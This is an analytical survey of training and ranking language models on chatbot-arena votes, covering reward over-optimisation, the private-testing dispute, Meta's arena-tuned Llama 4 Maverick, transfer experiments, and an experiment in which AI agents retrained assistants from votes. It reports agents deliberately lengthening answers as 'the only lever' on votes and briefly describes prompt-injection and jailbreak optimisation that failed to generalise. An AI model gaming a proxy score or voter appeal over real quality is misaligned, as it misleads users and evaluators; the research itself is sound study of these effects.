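At first quality improves, because the model stops giving the mediocre answer. Then it comes to rely on the gimmick, and quality ends up well below where it started. The reward never falls, so a developer who watches only the reward sees no reason to stop. This is over-optimisation, which means optimising a proxy so far that the thing it stood for stops improving or gets worse.

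Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured over-optimisation systematically in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, a method that writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed these curves:

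- best-of-n: true score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes how quickly optimisation raises the true score at first, and b how quickly the small reward model's errors erode that gain. Under best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = a/2b, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000.

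Larger reward models and more training comparisons both led to better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. A penalty on KL divergence did not help much in this setup. It had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

When a developer trains on arena votes, the reward model can misjudge what voters would choose, and voters can misjudge which answer is better. The 2022 curves from Gao and colleagues describe only the reward model's errors, because the experiments treated the large model's scores as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their work.

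Fresh votes help correct the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of training into k rounds, with a new reward model trained on new feedback before each one, raises the true score by b × d × log k. In the three-answer example, voters who disliked the gimmicks would soon vote against them after seeing many, but if voters liked them, further rounds would only confirm the mistake.

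*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which the true score could rise and then fall, but it could also keep rising, fall from the start, or fall first and then recover. The result depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects. For example, a reward model that scores every answer one point too high does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

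*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an experiment in which legal reasoning models were rewarded for surface features of the text. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, this reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. This is an extreme case because the researchers deliberately built the reward from surface features. Arena votes contain at least some information about quality, so optimising for them is more likely to improve quality at first.

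The curves of 2022 also left open how the number of comparisons affects the best result a developer can reach. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread of quality among the possible answers, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K is large enough, only more data can raise the limit, and only very slowly. Under this formula, having all of Arena's 82 million votes instead of the roughly 330,000 in the public releases would raise the limit by 19% if every answer were relevant to every prompt, and by 28% if only one in a hundred were. A company with privileged access to votes may therefore gain less from training on them than one would expect from the difference in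 vote counts.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 prompts from Arena's 140k release. As in 2022, a large reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters, made the choices instead of people. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best true score reached at each size. The square root of the logarithm fitted these peaks very well, although the plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward models. They also concluded that developers should increase the allowed divergence only with the logarithm of the amount of data. For best-of-n, this means that ten times as many votes justify choosing from about ten times as many answers.

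### The dispute over private testing

Developers were selecting model versions by their votes well before this theory was complete, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* made the practice controversial in 2025. Singh and colleagues collected arena battles from January to March of that year and worked out which company was behind each unnamed model. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, the family that included the Maverick model Meta had customised for voters. Meta had another 16 models in the separate image arena, for a total of 43. Google had 10 private versions in the main arena, and academic laboratories had none.

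To estimate how much such testing raises a score, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of versions with an average score of 1200, generated battles, and fitted scores with the Bradley–Terry model. The best of 20 versions scored about 50 points more than a single version. The paper's summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, which does not match the simulation and seems to come from an earlier draft.

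Arena's technical note responding to the 100-point claim, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the result comes entirely from the spread Singh and colleagues chose for their versions. The objection is correct, and it also applies to the revised figure. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a spread of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 would need a spread of 54. The simulation shows what happens if versions differ that much, but it isn't evidence that Meta's versions did.

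Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment in the live arena with models that can read images. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B under different names and two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both reached the final round of development.

| Models submitted | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Other models in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 17 | 4 |
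| Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 38 | 9 |

Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary statistical noise because their intervals overlap. Arena is right that the gap is noise. If these are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The experiment does show that luck alone can move a model past four competitors. But with margins of this size, submitting two copies and keeping the better score would add only about 6 points on average.

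The different versions are better evidence that selection raises scores. Two equally strong models would show a gap of 38 points only about 3% of the time, so one of the two probably appealed more to voters. But Singh and colleagues describe these scores as "the extreme ends" of what the two models obtained. If they picked the moment when the scores were furthest apart, chance could explain more of the gap. The result is compatible with the 27-point spread their simulation implies, but one pair of models is too little evidence to establish that spread.

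Arena ran its own simulation, based on real arena data, in which a developer submits many copies of the same model. After 50 tests and 3,000 votes, the best copy's score was about 11 points too high, and the error faded to zero as new votes came in. That figure is plausible, since a rough calculation from the vote counts gives about 14 points, or somewhat less if many votes are ties. But the error is still present at launch, when a company is most likely to advertise its rank. Arena promised to label such scores "provisional" until they receive 2,000 new votes. If the 3,000 test votes stay in the score, 60% of the error, or about 7 points, would remain when the label comes off.

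So Arena is right about luck, which adds little and does not last. But all 50 models in its simulation were identical, so the simulation leaves out real differences between versions. In its note, Arena treats those differences as harmless because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". That answers the criticism only if a higher arena score means a better model. In the example with 20 versions, half of the lasting gain was appeal, and Arena's claim that any sizeable boost must come from substantial improvements would be wrong about that half. Arena seems to regard appeal as a kind of quality. In a public statement reported by The Decoder, it wrote that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

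The two sides also disagree about whether all developers had the same chance to test privately. Arena points out that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that private testing was open to every developer. Singh and colleagues reply that the policy did not mention testing many versions at once, and that only some developers seem to have known about it. They still presented private testing as their first finding in their NeurIPS slides at the end of 2025. Testing more versions than a competitor can change the ranking. With a spread of 28 points, a developer that tests 27 versions can expect its best to score about 57 points above its average. Singh and colleagues proposed a limit of three versions, which would reduce that advantage to 24 points. A developer testing 27 versions could therefore rank above one testing three even if its models were 30 points weaker on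 average.

Outsiders cannot correct for this because they don't know how many versions a developer tested or how similar they were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied the problem for fixed benchmarks, where all versions answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes. They calculated that choosing the best of 27 related versions calls for as much extra caution as choosing the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar the versions are. In an arena, versions receive different prompts and voters, so the chance errors in their scores are closer to independent, and similarity between versions probably reduces the need for caution by less.

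Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards publish the number of candidates and a record showing that the developer settled on them before seeing any feedback. The record matters because their correction no longer holds if a developer uses the votes on one batch of versions to build the next. Alternatively, an operator can score the chosen version on new data. In an arena, new votes would remove the luck from that version's score, but only a test that does not depend on voters' tastes could show how much of the remaining gain comes from quality.

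Some people may also try to change a ranking with dishonest votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* cites research from 2025 in which a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million were enough to change the top places significantly. Researchers have proposed defences such as authenticating voters, limiting how often they can vote and detecting suspicious patterns.

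## Does training on arena data help outside the arena?

Singh and colleagues tested whether gains from arena data carry over to other tasks by training three models that differed only in the amount of arena data used.

### Three models with different shares of arena data

All three models started from a 7-billion-parameter base model that Cohere uses for its Command models. The training examples came from arena battles and from Cohere's private collection, which covers instruction following, mathematics, programming and work in several languages. Arena samples made up 0% of the first model's mix, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. Each model trained for about 1,300 steps with 128 examples per step, or roughly 166,000 examples in all. That comes to about 50,000 arena examples for the second model and about 116,000 for the third.

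The main test was ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's team had selected from the site and published. Each model answered the prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o served as an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers in place of a person. It compared each model's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Singh and colleagues also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

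| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's abstract describes this as a gain of up to 112%. That is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%; the win rate rose by 26 percentage points. Relative gains depend heavily on the opponent. On the arena's scale, the third model was about 204 points stronger than the first. Against an opponent that the first model beat half the time, the same improvement would have raised the win rate from 50% to 76%, a relative gain of 53%.

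An improvement of 204 points is still very large, even though Singh and colleagues trained each mixture only once and did not tune any settings. About three quarters of the gain came with the first 30% of arena data, and going up to 70% added only about 50 points. With 500 prompts, the margin of error on each win rate is about 4 percentage points.

Singh and colleagues conclude from the MMLU scores that the gains are highly specific to the arena and do not generalise. One knowledge test is weak evidence for that. MMLU mostly tests facts that a model learns while being trained to predict text, and a short round of fine-tuning rarely changes those much. The scores would probably have stayed flat even if the models had improved at many other tasks. They also did not fall steadily as the share of arena data rose, since the model with the most arena data lost 0.6 points and the one with less lost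 2.1. Singh and colleagues call this a clear divergence from the ArenaHard results in the main text, but their description in an appendix, that all three models scored very similarly on MMLU, is more accurate.

Tests of programming, mathematics and languages other than English would have been more informative. The arena samples replaced training examples for those skills, so any drop in performance from using arena data should have appeared there first.

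### The judge and the source of the answers

Arena objected that the 112% gain does not apply to the arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts and no person judged the answers. In the abstract, Singh and colleagues claim the gain only for ArenaHard, and they kept the figure there for NeurIPS. They also write that training on arena data can significantly improve a model's ranking, but no human votes support that claim.

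Their defence is that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with the arena's rankings. This is awkward for Arena, because its own team published the test and many developers use it to predict how a model will do in the arena. But a high correlation among existing models does not guarantee that a model trained for one test will do equally well on the other. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it did not. AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions with an LLM judge, has a 98% rank correlation with the arena, but it overrated a preference-optimised version of Google's Gemma 2 9B compared with that model's arena score. Other models that it overrated had also been preference-optimised.

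Singh and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their models learned to imitate the answers in the training data, and the experiment did not test training on votes. Arena answers come from many models, including the best of their time. If they were better than the answers in Cohere's own pool, the models may have improved simply by imitating stronger models, and equally good answers to other prompts might have helped just as much.

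The judge was an OpenAI model, which could have added to this effect. Zhu and colleagues cite 2025 research in which LLM judges favoured text from themselves or closely related models. OpenAI's models took part in a large share of arena battles, so a model that imitates arena answers probably picks up some of their style.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, separated the effect of better training answers from the effect of training on the right kind of text, though for a different task. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write summaries and tested it on news articles, where an LLM judge compared its summaries with human ones. After training to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts, the model won 36% of the comparisons. Imitating a stronger model's summaries of Reddit posts instead raised its win rate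 by 8 points, to 44%, and imitating the stronger model's summaries of news articles raised it by another 39 points, to 83%.

If arena data work similarly, the gain on ArenaHard comes partly from better answers, but more from the similarity between the training and test prompts. News summaries are much more uniform than arena prompts, though, so the proportions could be quite different.

Imitation can also pass on habits that a judge overlooks. About 10% of the news summaries from models trained on the stronger model's output followed a stock pattern beginning with "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of the human summaries.

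### How far old prompts predict new ones

Arena's founders argue that a developer cannot overfit to prompts nobody has written yet. Singh and colleagues checked how new the prompts are, using 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models received from the arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates shrank the data by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The figure was 9% when they also counted near-copies, which they identified with a model that measures similarity of meaning.

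Some of the duplicates within a month may come from single battles between two Cohere models, which both received the same prompt. Cohere was testing several private versions in March, when duplication peaked. Such battles do not affect the overlap between December and January.

About 91% of the December prompts had no close copy in January, so memorising old prompts would help with only a small share of votes. An AI developer can gain more by learning what visitors tend to ask. The site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out long documents. Many visitors are software developers, and Singh and colleagues suspect that puzzles, mathematics problems and questions like how many r's are in "strawberry" are more common there than elsewhere. In the 33k release, dozens of questions concern *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer. A company whose customers mostly want help with contracts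 or customer service would learn little about their needs from such prompts.

Knowledge of the prompt mix also goes out of date. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The share of Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025. Singh and colleagues infer that a large sample of one month's prompts would help a developer do significantly better the next month. This is plausible, but their training experiment did not test it, because ArenaHard's prompts are fixed.

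Developers receive very different amounts of arena data. Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share from the number of battles its models had played. Proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, 83 open-weight models received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and similar laboratories. By this estimate, OpenAI alone received more than a million requests, while the academic and non-profit laboratories together received around 50,000.

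Arena's figure of 40.9% for open models differs from these estimates mostly because it uses a different definition. The paper's open-weight and open-source shares add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the share of the data that went to models whose weights anyone can download.

The inequality may matter less than it appears from these numbers. In the fine-tuning experiment, the first 50,000 arena examples produced most of the gain, and the public releases contain several times as many conversations, so a small developer could probably get much of the benefit from them. But it could not get last month's prompts, which are the more valuable part of what the large companies receive if the mix of prompts keeps changing.

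### Llama 4 Maverick

Llama 4 Maverick is the best-documented case of a company tuning a model for the arena. When Meta launched it on 5 April 2025, *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) advertised a score of 1417, enough for second place, for an "experimental chat version" that was different from the model people could download.

Arena said in its statement of 8 April, reproduced by Willison, that the entry was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a model customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could read the answers. It also added the downloadable version to the arena and promised to change its policies.

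The downloadable version was in 32nd place on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025), and in 35th place later that month, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The fall of 30 places may be less dramatic than it sounds, since The Decoder pointed out that the differences in score between models were often marginal and that an older Qwen 2.5 model ranked above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The released Maverick also did reasonably well on the capability index in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, where it ranked 15th of 101 models at launch. The two rankings cover different sets of models, so the places are not directly comparable.

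Meta did not accept that it had done anything unusual. In the news report *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, spokesperson Ashley Gabriel called the entry a "chat optimized version" that also performed well in the arena, and said Meta experimented with many custom variants.

Zuckerberg was more open about the tuning in his interview with Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg*. He said it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top of the leaderboard, and that the released version had no such tuning. He also said that optimising too much for benchmarks like the arena had "led us astray", because it had not produced the best product, the most usage or the best feedback in Meta AI, the company's assistant.

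Zuckerberg's account is rare testimony from a developer about whether arena gains transfer, but it comes without figures, and he had a motive to play down a ranking in which the released model had done badly. He said Meta would still follow users' preferences, but would learn them from what people in its own products say they want and how they behave. Meta's complaint was that arena visitors ask for different things from its own users, which is a reason to collect votes from the people who will use the model rather than to stop using votes.

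Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave a harsher account to the Financial Times in January 2026. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the results "were fudged a little bit" and the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. If that is accurate, it is evidence against full transfer from the arena to other tests, because the team would not have needed to switch models if one version had been best on all of them.

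Meta's launch post suggests why one version of Maverick might not be best at everything. Meta said the hardest part of the model's post-training was balancing conversation, reasoning and different types of input. It found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO could constrain the model too much before reinforcement learning and lower its accuracy in reasoning, programming and mathematics, so it kept both stages light and removed more than half of the fine-tuning examples because they were too easy.

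The post does not explain how the experimental version differed. Meta may have trained it on arena votes or other human preferences, or may have relied on picking the best of its 27 private versions. Maverick shows that a company can gain many places by tuning for voters, but how much of that gain came from arena data is unknown. A proper test of transfer would compare the experimental and released versions on the same programming, mathematics and document tasks.

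### Arena data in the training of other models

Singh and colleagues think companies are probably making active use of the arena data they hold, though they infer this from the rewards for a high rank rather than from the companies' training records. Documented uses include the RouteLLM project and fine-tuning on *VisionArena* conversations. Zhu and colleagues used the arena scores alone, without the votes or conversations.

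They started from a flaw in reward models. Five popular reward models mostly gave higher scores to models with higher arena scores, as one would hope, but they scored a few models' answers much more generously than arena voters did. The worst mismatch was between the tuned Gemma model that AlpacaEval had also overrated and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Their correction, called CHARM, works as follows:

1. Both models answer the same 20,000 instructions, and the reward model scores every answer.
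2. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two models' arena scores into the share of comparisons that the Gemma model should win.
3. The researchers find one constant to add to all of the Gemma model's reward scores, so that its average win probability under the reward model matches that share.
4. They use the adjusted scores to decide the winner of each pair again, and train the reward model on the new winners.

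Suppose the arena scores imply that the overrated model should win 40% of comparisons, but the reward model predicts 80%. The constant is then negative, so many close pairs change winner, while pairs in which the overrated model's answer is far ahead keep theirs. The reward model can learn from the changed pairs which features it had been overvaluing.

Zhu and colleagues tested the corrected reward models on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. Average accuracy across the five reward models rose by 2.5 points on chat questions, 0.7 on programming and 0.1 on mathematics, and fell by 0.2 on safety. Training on the same pairs without the correction left average chat accuracy almost unchanged, so the gain came from the arena information. The reward model that started with the smallest mismatch gained almost nothing.

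Most of the improvement was therefore in chat, the activity closest to what arena visitors do, with little benefit or harm elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues then used one of the corrected reward models to choose training pairs for DPO. The resulting version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 2.4 points higher than the original on IFEval, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste because it tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Some of this small gain may come from DPO itself, since the comparison is with the model before DPO.

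The method needs only two numbers from a public leaderboard, so any developer can use it. It also assumes that the arena scores are right. If voters overrate a model because of its style, the correction will train the reward model to overrate that style too.

### Preference optimisation in a new domain

The Reddit and news experiment of Karouzos and colleagues, which did not use arena data, also tested how well the effects of preference optimisation carry over from one kind of task to another. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on human summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it further on people's choices between such summaries, using either DPO or GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores several of the model's own answers with a reward model and compares them. The percentages are win rates against human summaries.

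| Stage of training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| After fine-tuning on Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| After DPO on Reddit preferences | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| After GRPO on Reddit preferences | 62.6% | 58.8% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO specialises too much in the domain it trains on, because it scores 32 points higher on Reddit posts than on news articles, while the gap for GRPO is 4 points. But the base model already had a gap of 29 points. Compared with the fine-tuned model, DPO added 30 points on Reddit posts and 22 on news articles, so almost three quarters of the gain carried over to news. GRPO scored about the same as DPO on news, and its gap is small mainly because it improved so little on Reddit posts.

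A model whose arena score rises far more than its other results may still have improved at other work, and it has not necessarily become worse at anything. The size of the gap shows how misleading the arena score would be as a measure of that other work. To find out whether the training was useful, a developer has to compare the model's performance on that work before and after training.

The result also depends on how different the new domain is. When Karouzos and colleagues moved from engineering questions to cooking questions, both from Reddit, win rates differed much less between the two domains. But part of this apparent success came from a lenient judge. Models trained on engineering answered cooking questions in an engineer's style. One explained the vegetables under a roasting turkey almost entirely in terms of fat, smoke and burning. When a second judge accounted for such mismatches,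 models trained only on engineering lost 3 to 4 points. An LLM judge can therefore overestimate transfer by rewarding a clear, orderly answer that a subject expert would find odd.

Arena training probably transfers well to other short conversations with an assistant, since arena prompts cover many topics. Long programming jobs and work on large documents differ more from arena conversations, and the experiments with summaries and cooking questions cannot show how much of the gain would carry over to them.

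Gains from optimising for a single score can also fail to transfer to other tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), teams of AI agents searched for training methods to fix known weaknesses in a model. One team worked on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, and could see its score on only one benchmark. Its best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it achieved 2% and −12%.

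A larger trial on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, had a similar result. Three teams trained and scored 453 methods, and the winning methods made almost no difference on average to scores on three benchmarks the teams had not seen. The researchers' remedy is to score every method on several benchmarks at once, so that a trick that works on only one gains little. How well a method generalised also depended on which benchmark the agents had optimised for, in a way the researchers found hard to predict.

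An arena score comes from far more varied prompts than any of those benchmarks, which should make narrow tricks less effective. But the votes all come from the same kind of voter and in the same format, and a developer can still exploit both. Adding tests with objectively checkable answers would cover some of what the votes miss. Huang and colleagues used both kinds of measurement. After the second round of training, eight of their ten models were more popular with voters, while the gains on benchmarks were modest overall.

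## An experiment that fed votes back to ten models

RSI Arena, which Huang and colleagues ran in September and October 2026, is the most direct test so far of what happens when developers train on arena votes. The developers were ten AI agents, each built on a different company's model, and they saw the votes on their assistants only before the second of two rounds of training. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

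### Ten assistants from one base model

The agents started from Nemotron 3.5 Lightning Base, a 30-billion-parameter model from the chip maker NVIDIA that had not gone through post-training. Each agent had six days, 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour) and $300 for calls to AI models. It chose its own data and wrote its own training code. Huang and colleagues asked for the strongest model possible and told the agents that people would help judge it, but did not name a benchmark or mention safety.

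Visitors voted online and at COLM, a conference on language models in San Francisco, so many of them probably worked in AI. Huang and colleagues discarded votes from visitors who had not had time to read both answers. They also added battles in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed this check 100 times out of 102. Surge's complaint about skimming therefore applies less to these votes than to those on the public arena. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed the checks. Huang and colleagues used only 795 of these for the ratings because they left out battles in which the models could search the web.

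NVIDIA has released its own assistant version of the same base model, NVIDIA Instruct, which was the baseline in both rounds. After style control, the assistant trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored level with NVIDIA Instruct, and the other nine were 56 to 207 points behind.

### What the agents did with the votes

For the second round, each agent received records of the battles its own assistant had played, which numbered from 213 to 276 depending on the assistant. Each record contained the visitor's questions, both answers and the vote, but not the other model's name. Each agent had 72 hours, 500 GPU-hours and $150. Huang and colleagues did not tell the agents what patterns the votes contained. Most of the details below come from the agents' descriptions of their methods in their models' documentation.

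Four agents used the battles as preference pairs. In its last training run, Grok 4.7 combined 292 pairs from battles with 468 others, most of which corrected its assistant's mistakes. Gemini 3.8 Flash mixed 920 pairs from its battles with 3,000 older ones and stopped after only 10 GPU-hours. MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Kimi K3 each ran eleven rounds of DPO. Kimi K3 paired the answer people preferred with a new answer from its assistant, which it treated as the worse of the two.

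Another four agents trained their assistants to imitate the winning answers, including those written by opponents. GLM-5.3 tried DPO on its battles but dropped it, then repeated 140 winning answers 40 times among other training data. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated its winning answers 60 times. Muse Spark 1.3 went back to the base model and trained a new assistant on a mix that included the winning answers. Step 5 Preview also wrote exercises based on its battles, and chose the best of about 75 training runs.

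GPT-6 Astra read 170 of its battles, wrote 76 corrected answers and trained on those instead of imitating either side. The training included a penalty for diverging from its earlier assistant, and the final run took less than one GPU-hour.

MiniMax M3.1 Flash used its own assistant to answer public chat prompts and mathematics problems, then trained on a selection of those answers. It had access to its battles and may have read them, but it did not train on them, so its results cannot be counted as effects of training on votes.

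With so few votes, the battles probably worked more like bug reports than like the large datasets developers normally use for preference optimisation. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. The agents could instead read individual conversations. They noticed incomplete answers, needless refusals, repetition and answers that broke off early, and changed their data and prompts in response. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about training on hundreds of thousands of votes, where nobody reads most of the conversations.

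### Results with voters

A second arena ran for two days with the ten new assistants and NVIDIA Instruct, and supplied 1,096 votes for the ratings. Huang and colleagues compared each assistant's rating gap with NVIDIA Instruct in the two arenas, controlling for style. The table lists each assistant under the name of the agent that trained it, with its median answer length in tokens (words or parts of words).

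| Assistant trained by | Use of the battles | Median answer length | Gap to NVIDIA Instruct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | imitated winning answers | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 | +172 |
| Step 5 Preview | imitated winning answers | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 | +98 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | did not train on them | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 | +68 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | imitated winning answers | 269 → 375 | −156 → −96 | +60 |
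| Gemini 3.8 Flash | preference pairs | 358 → 382 | −113 → −68 | +45 |
| Grok 4.7 | preference pairs | 454 → 401 | −56 → −46 | +10 |
| GLM-5.3 | imitated winning answers | 523 → 414 | −70 → −61 | +9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | rewrote answers | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 | +6 |
| Kimi K3 | preference pairs | 394 → 468 | −112 → −125 | −13 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | preference pairs | 335 → 322 | −69 → −83 | −14 |

Eight of the ten assistants gained on NVIDIA Instruct, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Of the nine whose agents trained on votes, seven gained, but the median across the nine was only 10 points, which would raise a 50% win rate to 51%. The MiniMax-trained assistant, the only one trained without votes, gained more than seven of the other nine did, which suggests that three more days of training can help a lot even without votes.

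Imitating winning answers seems to have worked better than training on preference pairs, with a median gain of 79 points against a median loss of 1 or 2. But the agents that used imitation had trained the three lowest-rated assistants of the first round, which had the most room to improve. Assistants that do badly in one small round of voting also tend to recover a little in the next by chance. GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7 started from similar positions and used different methods, and their assistants gained almost the same number of points.

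Imitation also mixes the effect of the votes with the effect of copying stronger models. When an assistant has lost most of its battles, most of the winning answers come from stronger models. The agents used the votes to choose which answers to copy, but copying opponents' answers at random might also have helped. Singh and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment had the same problem.

The DeepSeek-trained assistant improved most. In the first round, its median answer was 61 tokens, or a few sentences, and 21% of its answers were shorter than 150 characters. Its agent then trained it on winning answers and rewrote its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. The median answer grew to 508 tokens. The assistant had trailed NVIDIA Instruct by 207 points and now trailed by 35, which raised its expected win rate between answers of similar style from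 23% to 45%. Style control should have removed most of the credit for length itself. The remaining gain probably came from answering questions more fully, since a few sentences are often not enough.

Some agents deliberately pursued length. In the first round, the longer answer had won 72% of decisive votes. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its system prompt and training answers to get longer responses. Another used a reward model to choose prompts and versions. By the agent's own measurement, that reward model agreed with voters about as often as answer length alone did. Huang and colleagues found no attempts to persuade voters or tamper with the arena.

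However, answer length does not explain every gain. The Step-trained assistant gained 98 points while its answers stayed the same length. The Astra-trained assistant's median answer fell from 519 tokens to 305, yet it stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct under style control. Without style control, its gap to NVIDIA Instruct widened from 21 points to 93.

In a short extra round between the top models, voters confirmed NVIDIA's lead, choosing NVIDIA Instruct over the Astra-trained assistant in 39 of 65 battles and the Astra-trained assistant in 18. The other eight were undecided. Whether the Astra-trained assistant improved therefore depends on whether its voters were right to prefer longer answers. Without style control, seven of the ten assistants gained on NVIDIA Instruct, including six of the nine whose agents used votes.

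### Results on benchmarks

Huang and colleagues also ran 20 benchmarks after each round. For the 12 on which NVIDIA Instruct beat the base model by more than 10 points, they calculated how much of that gap each assistant had closed:

progress = 100 × (assistant's score − base model's score) / (NVIDIA Instruct's score − base model's score)

An assistant's overall progress is the median of its 12 results. The typical assistant gained 2 points in the second round, or 3 excluding the MiniMax-trained one. The Astra-trained assistant did best, rising from 76% to 87% of the gap, mainly because it followed instructions better.

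Only 53 of the 120 individual scores rose. The typical assistant improved by 6 points of the gap on a test of multi-turn conversation, 5 on precise instructions and 4 on difficult arena prompts. It lost 4 points on scientific programming and 2 to 3 on two knowledge tests. These changes are small, but the improvements were in the skills closest to what arena visitors see, which fits the pattern in the transfer experiments.

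Assistants that gained more with voters did not tend to gain more on benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two changes was −0.19, where 1 would mean the same ranking on both and 0 no relation. Without the MiniMax-trained assistant, it was about −0.07. The DeepSeek-trained assistant gained 172 points with voters but 4 on benchmarks. With ten assistants, however, Huang and colleagues could not have distinguished a correlation below about 0.65 from chance, so they could easily have missed a moderate link.

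The correlation between benchmark progress and style-controlled ratings also fell, from 0.72 in the first round to 0.30 in the second. Goodhart's law may explain some of the drop, since agents had now seen what voters liked, but the MiniMax-trained assistant also contributed. It lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly because its answers no longer ended in the format needed for automatic scoring. On one science test, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the required last line, up from 80 in the first round. Without this assistant, the correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.43.

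The range of the ten assistants' ratings had also narrowed, from 208 points to 132. When ratings are closer, chance errors change their order more easily, and any correlation with another test tends to weaken. With so few assistants, the whole drop could be due to chance.

Even before any agent saw a vote, benchmark scores did not always match voters' preferences. The Muse-trained assistant scored 66.7% on a mathematics competition, compared with 21.7% for NVIDIA Instruct, but placed eighth of ten in the first round of voting. It had learned to reason at length before answering. In 8.6% of its arena answers, the reasoning used up the available space, and the arena had to prompt it for a final answer.

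### Honesty, facts and harmful requests

Huang and colleagues measured honesty with a test from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). A model first answers a neutrally worded question about a fact, which establishes what it believes. It then faces a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a press release for a company with something to hide. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief. The honesty score is the percentage of examples without a lie.

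For factual reliability, they used 600 questions from a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed to discourage guessing. Its instructions tell the model that it is better not to answer than to answer wrongly, and the score is:

index = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

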